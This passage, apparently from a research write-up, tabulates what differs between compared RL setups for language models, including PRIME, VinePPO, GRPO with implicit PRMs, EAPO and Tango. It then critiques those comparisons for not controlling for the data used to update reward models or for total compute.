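| PRIME and outcome-only RLOO | Initial policy, number of steps | A second model, 28% more time per step |
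| PRIME and VinePPO | Initial policy, problems, number of steps, hardware | The whole method of assigning credit |
| GRPO with an ordinary implicit PRM and with IPVRM | Initial policy, RL algorithm | The reward model's training loss |
| EAPO with a fixed and an updated judge | Initial judge, initial policy | Data and compute for fine-tuning the judge |
| Tango and outcome-only RL | RL algorithm | A verifier, its training and its sampling |

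Only the EurusPRM and EAPO comparisons test the effect of updating the reward model, and neither controls for the amount of training data. The updated model is trained on newer solutions, but also on more of them. As with refreshes, a control run could train the non-updated model on the same number of extra solutions from the starting policy.

None of the comparisons matches total compute exactly. This probably matters little for PRIME, which reached the same training reward as RLOO in about half the time. It could matter more for Tango, because its verifier writes a judgment of every solution, and an outcome-only run could use that time to generate more solutions.
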